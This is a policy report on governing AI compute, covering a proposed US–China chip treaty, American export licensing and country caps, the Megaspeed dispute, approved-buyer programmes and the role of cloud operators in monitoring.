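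Countries would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, on the spot. Companies would still own their hardware, as American utilities have owned their nuclear fuel since 1964, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

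A council, initially of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Scher and colleagues compare it with the IAEA's board, but each council member could veto decisions, while no single country can do so on the IAEA's 35-member board. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections, apparently by consensus, so either power might be able to block an inspection of itself. To reduce this danger, the draft allows both governments to keep gathering their own intelligence about each other. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, members could take other steps to disrupt it.

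The draft also restricts research into better training methods. The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, so two years of progress would let fewer than two H100s do the work of 16. Without research limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They admit that parts of the treaty could help an authoritarian government, but they think a race to build superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

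They also acknowledge that governments do not currently want such a treaty. In an earlier MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher suggested that governments could build the means to halt AI development before they agreed whether to use them. Some of those means do not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty hardware-based methods of control and found that those most useful for checking compliance with a treaty were the least developed.

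### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the meeting in Shenzhen that the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He did not mention limits on chips or training.

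Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to set up a way to report AI incidents, but not to reach a broader agreement on governing AI. One likely subject of a warning would be an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, as the Soviet Union believed in 1946, so it has a similar reason to reject a freeze.

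### Comparing chips with plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. Inspectors can count them, without having to weigh material or estimate how much has stuck to a pipe. If a register lists 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,992, eight are missing. As with Iraq, however, the count covers only declared chips, and companies had bought large numbers before any international register existed.

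Counting chips also reveals less about what their owner is doing than inspecting uranium does. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that weapons need much more highly enriched uranium than power stations do, and that inspectors can measure the enrichment. But the same AI chip can run a permitted model in the morning and train a forbidden one in the afternoon without leaving its rack.

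Inspectors would therefore need to account for computing time as well as chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If training runs at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, a forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 10 per cent of the total. The same run would need only 1 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips. As in the large plutonium plant, a violation of a given size is harder to notice at a larger site. The inspectors would also have to know what the rest of the time was used for, and the operator's customers may want to keep that secret.

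Renting computing power, which already weakens export controls, would also complicate inspection. A country must physically have plutonium to use it, but a data centre's users could be abroad, so an IAEA-style inspector at the site might never meet them. Under the plan from Trager and colleagues, governments would have to decide whether the regulator of the user, the operator or the data centre was responsible, to prevent forum shopping.

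Finally, plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, while AI chips are out of date within a few years. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because a country can't stockpile enough chips to stay at the frontier for long, and cutting off its supply soon hurts it. However, the IAEA has used the figure of 8 kilograms for decades, whereas the MIRI treaty's limits might need to fall every year as algorithms improve. The treaty's technical staff could lower them at once in an emergency, but after thirty days either the United States or China could veto the change.

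## American chip export licences and country quotas

An international chip agency has only been proposed, but the United States already does part of its work alone, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to sell most advanced AI chips in almost any country. In January 2025, it also limited how many chips most countries could own.

### How officials decide on a licence

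The seller, not the buyer, applies for the licence. BIS decides only on a complete application with supporting documents, so its officers start from the exporter's account of who the customer is and how it will use the chips. Published policies set how sceptical the officers should be. They should normally grant the licence under a "presumption of approval" and refuse it under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" leaves them free to decide either way.

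Under an executive order that President Clinton issued in 1995, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application. If they disagree with BIS or with each other, the case moves up through three committees:

| Stage | Who decides | How | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS licensing officers | Approve, refuse, return or refer the case | 9 days |
| Referral | Defense, State and Energy | Each makes a recommendation; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
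| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom Commerce appoints | Usually alone, after hearing the other departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the four departments | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries | Majority vote | 11 days |
| President | The president | Final decision | None |

A department that is overruled has five days to appeal to the next level. Officials should settle a case or send it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for missing information.

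The Commerce chair of the Operating Committee can overrule the other three departments. The departments vote only if one of them appeals the chair's decision, and a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal. Commerce therefore tends to win disputes that are too small to interest senior officials in the other departments.

Reuters reported that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an export licence application in the 2023 fiscal year, and denied 2 per cent of nearly 38,000 applications. By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and one official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. Reuters' sources blamed turmoil inside the bureau. Delays are expensive for chip makers because a better model may replace a chip within a year or two.

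### Chips designed around the limits

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. Officials expected the Chinese armed forces to use AI for military planning, weapons design and electronic warfare, and the security services to use it to track citizens. The first rule covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it in China without a licence.

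In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. A chip now fell into the strictest category if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a seller could have avoided the strictest category by splitting one large chip into several small, fast ones. A looser category covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

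Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 was just below the limits of both categories, but in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the chip. BIS can impose this requirement by writing to a single company. Companies can design around a published threshold because they know exactly what they may sell. A letter makes that harder, but companies that can receive one at any time cannot plan their products with much confidence.

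The 2023 controls also required sellers to get a licence to supply the chips, anywhere in the world, to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers also needed a licence to supply any buyer in certain countries, of which there were about 40 before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

### A limit for each country

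A week before President Biden left office, his administration issued a much broader rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, then made exceptions according to where the buyer was:

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certified how they would use the chips; no cap |
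| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | Licence needed above a small yearly amount; a national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Presumption of denial, as before |

The cap was 790 million TPP. At 15,800 TPP for each H100, this comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

That was the total buyers in one country could have installed by the end of 2027, not a yearly allowance. Chips stopped counting towards it if they broke down or if their owners sold or moved them elsewhere.

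Fifty thousand H100s are two and a half times the number in the Amazon machine described earlier. If a country put all of them into one cluster and ran them at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two months. BIS intended the limits to let these countries build any model except the most advanced. But all licensed buyers in a country shared the cap, so no single company was likely to get all of it.

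Every country in the middle group had the same cap, which allowed India about one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland about one for every eight. BIS was mainly trying to prevent anyone in these countries from building a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Population matters much less for that purpose than it would for meeting each country's needs.

BIS could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips. It gave companies it had approved in advance separate and much larger limits, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that their chips did not count against the host country's cap. This combination of a modest default for everyone and a much larger amount for a few was close to the rule that He and colleagues found best for a centre with little information.

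BIS required a purchase order with each application to stop exporters from reserving part of a cap for sales they might never make. A licence would normally last only one year. American officials had struggled with a similar problem in 1943, when agencies requested more steel than they could use.

### Small orders

A buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence:

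26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as relief for universities, hospitals and research organisations and excluded such orders from the national caps.

Under the exemption, thirty companies each buying their full yearly amount could together have obtained slightly more than the national cap, and could have done so again the next year. BIS therefore limited the exemption to direct sales from the exporter to the owner of the chips, which ruled out distributors. Each buyer had to certify how much it had already received that year from all sellers, and exporters had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These checks would not have detected one person buying through thirty companies unless someone investigated who owned them.

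### Reasons and objections

BIS gave three main reasons for the rule. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, so requiring licences only for certain countries left gaps. Even honest buyers could lose chips or models to thieves. Finally, officials wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread abroad. The White House also wanted the world's AI to keep running on American technology, which a complete ban would have made impossible. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole AI market.

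Nvidia complained that officials had written more than 200 pages of regulation in secret and that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The software company Oracle, which had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, claimed that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip makers by 80 per cent and hand it to China.

Both companies would have lost sales, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Chinese chip makers were poorly placed to take over the market. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. That would have filled the caps of only four countries. The companies' argument was stronger over the longer term, because a government that expects to hit its cap in 2027 has good reason to start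 working with another supplier in 2025.

Governments objected to their place in the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German company moving its chips to Poland would have had to comply with American law. Two European commissioners said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had chosen the top group partly by how well each government prevented diversion, but the published rule did not explain why particular countries had been left out.

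### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The caps therefore never stopped a sale, and nobody can say whether they would have prevented diversion or pushed customers towards Huawei. The risk-intelligence company Kharon noted that BIS had adopted much of the industry's criticism while aiming its remaining controls more narrowly at China.

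However, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. GAO decided in 2026 that it was, under a law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted anything. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the decision covered the instruction not to enforce the caps but not the planned repeal, which was not ready for review because Commerce had not yet taken the legal steps to carry it out.

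BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access.

Meanwhile, it had become unclear which older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance saying that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were. A spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that this had been the law since 2023. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says Trump administration officials disagreed over whether there had been a gap that might have let Chinese companies buy advanced chips abroad without a licence. One likely cause is that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the licence requirements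 for these chips, and the May 2025 announcement did not restore the old text.

### H200s for China

While the caps were unresolved, the administration loosened its policy on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The case-by-case review described earlier applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, while Nvidia's B200 is well above the limit at about 36,000.

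The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a seller must first import the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the tariff with the president's demand for a share of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

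The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, and will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Nvidia knows its order book and production schedule far better than BIS does, but it also wants to make the sale. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. If memory is as scarce as the Institute for Progress fears, Nvidia could not make such a certification truthfully.

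Sales of H200s to China and Macau are capped at half the volume sold to customers in the United States, so 400,000 American sales would allow 200,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises only while American customers keep buying H200s, so it will stop growing once they switch to newer chips.

The laboratory that tests the chips before export chooses a sample from each shipment and must not have a financial interest in the sale. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and list remote users from China and certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. But a laboratory in the United States can check only the chips themselves, while compliance with the conditions on remote use depends on a data centre in China.

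Oddly, the policy treats Chinese buyers differently depending on where they plan to use the chips. A Chinese company applying for H200s for a data centre in Beijing receives case-by-case review, but if it wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS will presume that it should refuse the application.

BIS may publish information from licence applications only with approval from senior Commerce officials, so most public evidence about sales comes from the companies. That evidence suggests few chips were sold at first. BIS started granting licences for the weaker H20 in August 2025, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October. In February 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had approved small numbers of H200s but that Nvidia had not yet earned revenue from them. Beijing was also discouraging purchases, so the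 low sales do not show how strictly BIS reviewed applications.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

The departments also disagreed over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Asia. In 2025 it was accused of illegally shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said there was no evidence of such exports (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Separately, its data centres in Southeast Asia rented computing power to Chinese customers, which export controls did not clearly cover.

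On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, the Departments of State and Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports his claim that only Commerce could act. Commerce said that the whole administration decides on listings.

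The formal procedure partly supports both departments. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds companies to the list by majority vote. If Bessent's account is right, three of those five departments were in favour. But Commerce chairs the committee, and members' 30 days to vote start only when the chair circulates a proposal. Commerce also publishes the listing, through BIS. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority, but its chair has much of the real authority.

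Bessent added that the delay went against the president's wishes. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, while Rediff's *Nvidia-China chip row exposes Trump administration rift* (2026) gives the older A100 as the limit. Neither version fits the January policy, under which BIS would consider licences for the more powerful H200.

According to unnamed sources cited by Axios and relayed in Freedom Bunker's *I Don’t Know* (2026), Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and November, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. Lutnick reportedly warned in November that new controls would start a trade war with China. Axios also reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at the White House on 5 November. A Commerce spokeswoman denied that this conversation took place, and the White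 House expressed complete confidence in Lutnick.

If Lutnick did fear a trade war, the administration had acted on the same fear before. In 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies mostly owned by listed firms, then suspended the measure less than two months later because of trade talks with Beijing, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). An official who delays a listing may therefore be weighing trade against security, a choice that a committee of export-control officials cannot make for the president.

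Nvidia was already in trouble when the dispute became public. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. China denies the allegation. Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS released the remote-access rule and credited its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

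WilmerHale gives one possible reason for Commerce's reluctance. BIS had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not go far enough, but then had to issue a rule that relied on that law. The Treasury could write the text, but it needed Commerce to publish it, because Congress gave Commerce the power over these exports.

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List later that month. American companies now need a licence to sell them chips or other controlled technology. The news came within about a day of Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang, which President Trump had pressed its board to do.

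Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* cites a government statement that Commerce started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. If so, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the government restricted it. But Nvidia had already supplied the company for years, and its list did not bind other sellers. The government's listing binds every American seller, but it does not take back the chips Megaspeed already has.

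## Firms approved in advance

Besides the Entity List, which is for buyers that American officials distrust, BIS keeps lists of companies it has already examined. These companies can receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The oldest list dates from 2007 and covers validated end users (VEUs).

### One examination instead of many licences

A company applying for VEU status chooses which sites to put forward and which goods they need. The committee that adds companies to the Entity List also decides on these applications. Under BIS regulations, it considers whether the company has done only acceptable work, how well it has complied with American export controls and whether officials should visit the site before approval. According to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, the company must use the goods only for civilian purposes and agree in writing to periodic American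 inspections.

The committee must vote unanimously to grant the status but can revoke it by majority vote, according to the copy of its procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. If only Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, one department can block a company's approval, and three can revoke it.

Advance approval saves paperwork. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that removing three plants from the list would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. At 29.7 minutes each, these would take 495 hours, or about 12 weeks' work for one person. That is a small burden for a large chip maker, which gains more from certainty. An archived BIS page, *Validated End-User Program*, presents certainty as a benefit of the status. Without it, a firm that needs a replacement machine has to wait to learn whether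 it may have one, and licences took an average of 38 days in 2023. Licensing officers also save time, which they can spend on buyers they know less about.

When officials approve a firm in advance, they give up the chance to stop a shipment. They can still learn what a plant received from export filings and company records, but only after the equipment has left. Inspectors can check whether the equipment is where it should be, though in China they need the government's cooperation to visit.

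### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan own chip plants in China that use American machines. When the United States restricted exports of these machines in October 2022, it gave the companies temporary exemptions, which South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction* describes as a one-year grace period. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its validated end-user programme to let the Korean companies keep importing most American equipment indefinitely.

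The Korean firms' plants in China mainly make memory chips, which AI data centres also need. By August 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*, Samsung made 40 per cent of its NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix made 30 per cent of its NAND in Dalian and 40 per cent of its DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi.

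On 29 August 2025, BIS announced it would withdraw VEU status from the Korean plants on 31 December. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) argued that the status put American companies at a disadvantage because no American-owned chip plant had the same privilege. Neither the announcement nor the rule accused the Korean companies of breaking their conditions. The rule did not mention TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which lost its status at the same time.

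BIS gave the companies 120 days to obtain licences. It said it intended to let them run their existing plants but not expand or upgrade them. Shortly before or after the deadline, the Commerce Department granted annual licences to all three. According to press reports reproduced on SoylentNews, TSMC said its licence covers all its suppliers, so they need not apply one by one. If the Korean licences work the same way, BIS probably received far fewer than 1,000 extra applications.

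| | Ordinary licence | VEU status | Annual licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | A particular transaction | Listed goods at listed sites | Specified equipment in set quantities |
| Lasts | Until the licence expires | Until the committee withdraws it | One year |
| Officials review purchases | Before each transaction | Afterwards | Once a year, in advance |
| New capacity in China | BIS intends to refuse | Possible with the listed goods | Not allowed |

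The annual licence restores much of the control officials gave up under VEU status, without requiring them to examine every spare part. Its main drawback is that a company must plan a plant that will run for decades around a one-year licence.

The companies have so far shown little sign of leaving China. Samsung raised its investment in Xi'an by 68 per cent in 2025, while SK Hynix doubled its investment in Wuxi and raised it by half in Dalian. An SK Hynix executive told Korea JoongAng Daily that China's share of the company's production had hardly changed. But the plants had VEU status throughout 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of the annual licences' effect. The companies may have hurried to invest before the status ended, and demand for memory was also rising.

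SK Hynix wants to fill an empty clean room at its second plant in Dalian with American machines. It argues that this is not an expansion because it finished the room in 2023. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has refused to allow equipment that adds capacity, although his department had not formally rejected the application by early November 2026. A separate licence to keep the existing Dalian plant supplied in 2027 was also still under negotiation then. *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, says the company wants to use revenue from Dalian to help fund two plants in New York State, which would cost about $45 billion.

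The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) confirms that SK hynix had received its 2026 licence for routine equipment. But the new machines would also need an exemption from American limits on investment in China. Lianhe Zaobao's *路透：美国对华出口限制令SK海力士纽约建厂计划受阻* (2026) reports that the Treasury, which grants these exemptions, would wait to see what the Commerce Department did. Leland Miller, who sits on a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would happen without White House approval. A yearly licence thus lets both sides bargain regularly, and the company can offer investment in America in exchange for a decision that is supposed to be about security.

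Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks placing heavy burdens on the companies whose investment it wants. BIS could reply that it ruled out expansion in August 2025, more than a year before the dispute became public, and has let existing plants keep running. This reply answers the complaint about surprise better than the complaint about cost.

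Withdrawing status from companies that have kept the rules can also weaken their reason to keep them. Suppose VEU status is worth $50 million a year to a plant, and a violation has a 10 per cent chance of being detected. If the plant expects to keep the status for ten years, losing it would cost $500 million, so the threat deters violations worth up to

10% × $500 million = $50 million

If the plant expects to lose its approved status after one year whatever it does, the threat of withdrawal deters only violations worth up to $5 million. The government still needs the power to withdraw approval when circumstances change, but that power deters more violations if companies believe good behaviour will protect their status.

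### Approval for data centres

In October 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security opened its Validated End User programme to data centres. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the bureau promised to judge applicants by "detailed and verifiable criteria". In countries where AI chip exports require a licence, an approved operator could equip a data centre without a separate licence for each shipment.

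The Diffusion Rule divided this programme into two versions three months later:

| | Universal approval | National approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in the United States or the 18 close allies and partners | Companies based anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |
| Where it applied | Most of the world | One country for each approval |
| Limits | At least 75 per cent of the company's AI computing power in the United States and the 18 countries; at most 7 per cent in any other country | About 320,000 H100s for each company in each country by the end of 2027 |

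American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Under both versions of the approval, operators had to meet federal standards for protecting sensitive cloud systems, guard their buildings, vet their staff and report regularly to BIS.

The universal limits were shares of a company's total chips, so they favoured the largest companies. A company with universal approval and a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than the national cap of 50,000, which did not apply to it. A company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there, and would have needed about 286,000 worldwide to build a cluster of 20,000.

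BIS used shares because it wanted most of the computing power of the leading AI companies to stay in the United States and allied countries, and a fixed limit that was generous for a small company would have been small for Amazon. Large operators can also spread the cost of guards, audits and secure networks over many more chips. But a small operator with an equally secure building would have had less freedom to expand abroad than a large one.

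BIS never enforced the wider rule, although the online federal regulations (eCFR) still listed the guidelines for data centres in July 2026. BIS removed the data-centre programme in November. The general VEU programme remains, according to the National Law Review.

The same November rule created a different privilege for American companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. For exempt exports, the exporter must instead report each month who received the chips, how many and how powerful they were. Checking a company's nationality is much simpler than examining every site, but it doesn't show how well the company protects its data centre.

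### Designers that foundries can rely on

A foundry also needs to know which customers it can trust, because it may not be able to tell how powerful a chip will be. BIS (2025) explained why in a rule on chip designers. A designer can lie about its chip, and the contract may prevent the foundry from studying the design file. Even if the foundry can study the file, it may struggle to work out the chip's performance. A customer can also order chips that seem to fall below the limit, then have another company package them into a product that exceeds it.

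BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips that combined more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. Since January 2025, foundries and packagers have therefore had to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. They can overcome the presumption by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packager needs BIS approval for its confirmation to count. They can also rely on the designer, if it has one of two kinds of status:

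- *Approved* designers have applied to BIS, and the committee that decides on VEUs has accepted them.
- *Authorised* designers have a temporary status. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of friendly countries, have no Chinese parent company, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

At first, designers could be authorised without applying for approval. From 13 April 2026 they would have had to apply, and would then have kept authorised status for only 180 days. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December, giving companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process their applications. A designer that applies on the last day loses its status on 29 June 2027 if BIS has not approved it by then. An honest company could therefore lose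 its status because of a backlog at BIS.

Under the November 2026 rule, a low transistor count is no longer enough for designers from the five countries listed above, or from a larger group that includes China and Israel. They generally have to be approved or authorised. Israeli companies cannot get authorised status, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

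BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in other countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper article, reports that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could suffer because they had used the old procedure to process foreign designers' orders quickly. The new procedure is also harder on start-ups than on established designers. A start-up has no compliance record and can look much like a shell company on paper. BIS has a sound reason to examine both, but honest start-ups have to wait while it does so.

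### The Emirates' list

In July 2026 BIS approved a list of buyers for a single country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A licence is still necessary to send advanced AI chips there, unless the final recipient and every end user are on the list. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the list covers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
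- G42, an Emirati AI company, and the related company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The list sets no limit on how many chips approved firms can receive. The investment company MGX is not on it, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX.

G42 had already made concessions to gain American trust. After its links with China drew criticism in Washington, it said it would phase out Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also made a binding security agreement, with assurances to both governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The published July rule does not include comparable conditions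 for each company on the list, only a provision that BIS will consider new applicants' record and ability to comply.

BIS expected the change to save about 50 licence applications a year, worth $950 in paperwork. A single application for a large data centre can cover thousands of chips, so BIS has given up more scrutiny than one might expect from so few applications.

Joining the list also involves fewer officials than joining the VEU programme. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no vote. This makes the process faster, but a company seeking to influence the decision has one main person to persuade. The rule mentions the Emirates' military cooperation and their investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, so commercial interests clearly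 carried some weight.

Most of the American companies on the list are among the largest in the world, and BIS did not explain how it chose them. The list includes OpenAI but not its competitor Anthropic. Other companies can apply, which partly answers the charge of favouritism, but until they are approved, their suppliers need licences that the listed companies' suppliers do not.

At first the list had a weak legal basis for the most powerful chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* points out that the regulation exempted approved buyers from the licence requirement only for a less powerful category of chips. For the most powerful ones, buyers had to rely on BIS's statement that it would not enforce the requirement against them. The November rule set new licence requirements for the Emirates but kept an exception for approved buyers.

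Approval does not exempt a company from end-use controls, including the November rule on remote access. G42, for example, would still need a licence to rent a Chinese company more computing power than that rule allows. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies" by that date or apply like everyone else, but the rule does not explain how they would qualify as U.S. companies.

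## Cloud and data-centre operators as gatekeepers

Approval lists and country licences control who may receive chips, but a company can rent computing time without receiving any chips. The 2023 controls covered chips shipped "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. They did not specify whether this included chips bought by a Malaysian data centre that then rented time on them to such a company. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the older rules arguably did not prevent such rentals.

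Data-centre operators bill their customers every month, whereas a chip seller may learn nothing more about a chip after delivering it. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed that operators do some of the state's monitoring.

### Four roles for operators

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that companies that provide compute should have legal duties as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They describe four roles:

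- A *securer* protects AI systems and the machines they run on, for example against thieves who want to copy a model's weights.
- A *record keeper* gives policymakers a view of who is using large amounts of compute.
- A *verifier* checks what customers are doing.
- An *enforcer* acts against customers who break the rules, for example by cutting off their access.

An operator already has commercial reasons to keep its machines secure, and it records usage for billing. Only verification and enforcement are likely to drive customers away.

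Heim and colleagues used President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as their case study. The United States was beginning to require records from compute providers, and they explored how it could add verification and enforcement. They consider international coordination essential. Without it, a customer refused by American operators could rent elsewhere.

### What an operator can see

| Question | What the operator usually has | What it may miss |
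|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company documents, payment details, internet addresses | The real owner behind a shell company or reseller |
| How much compute does it use? | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Chips rented from other operators |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Patterns in power use and network traffic | Work that produces similar patterns |
| What is the model for? | The customer's own description | Almost everything else |

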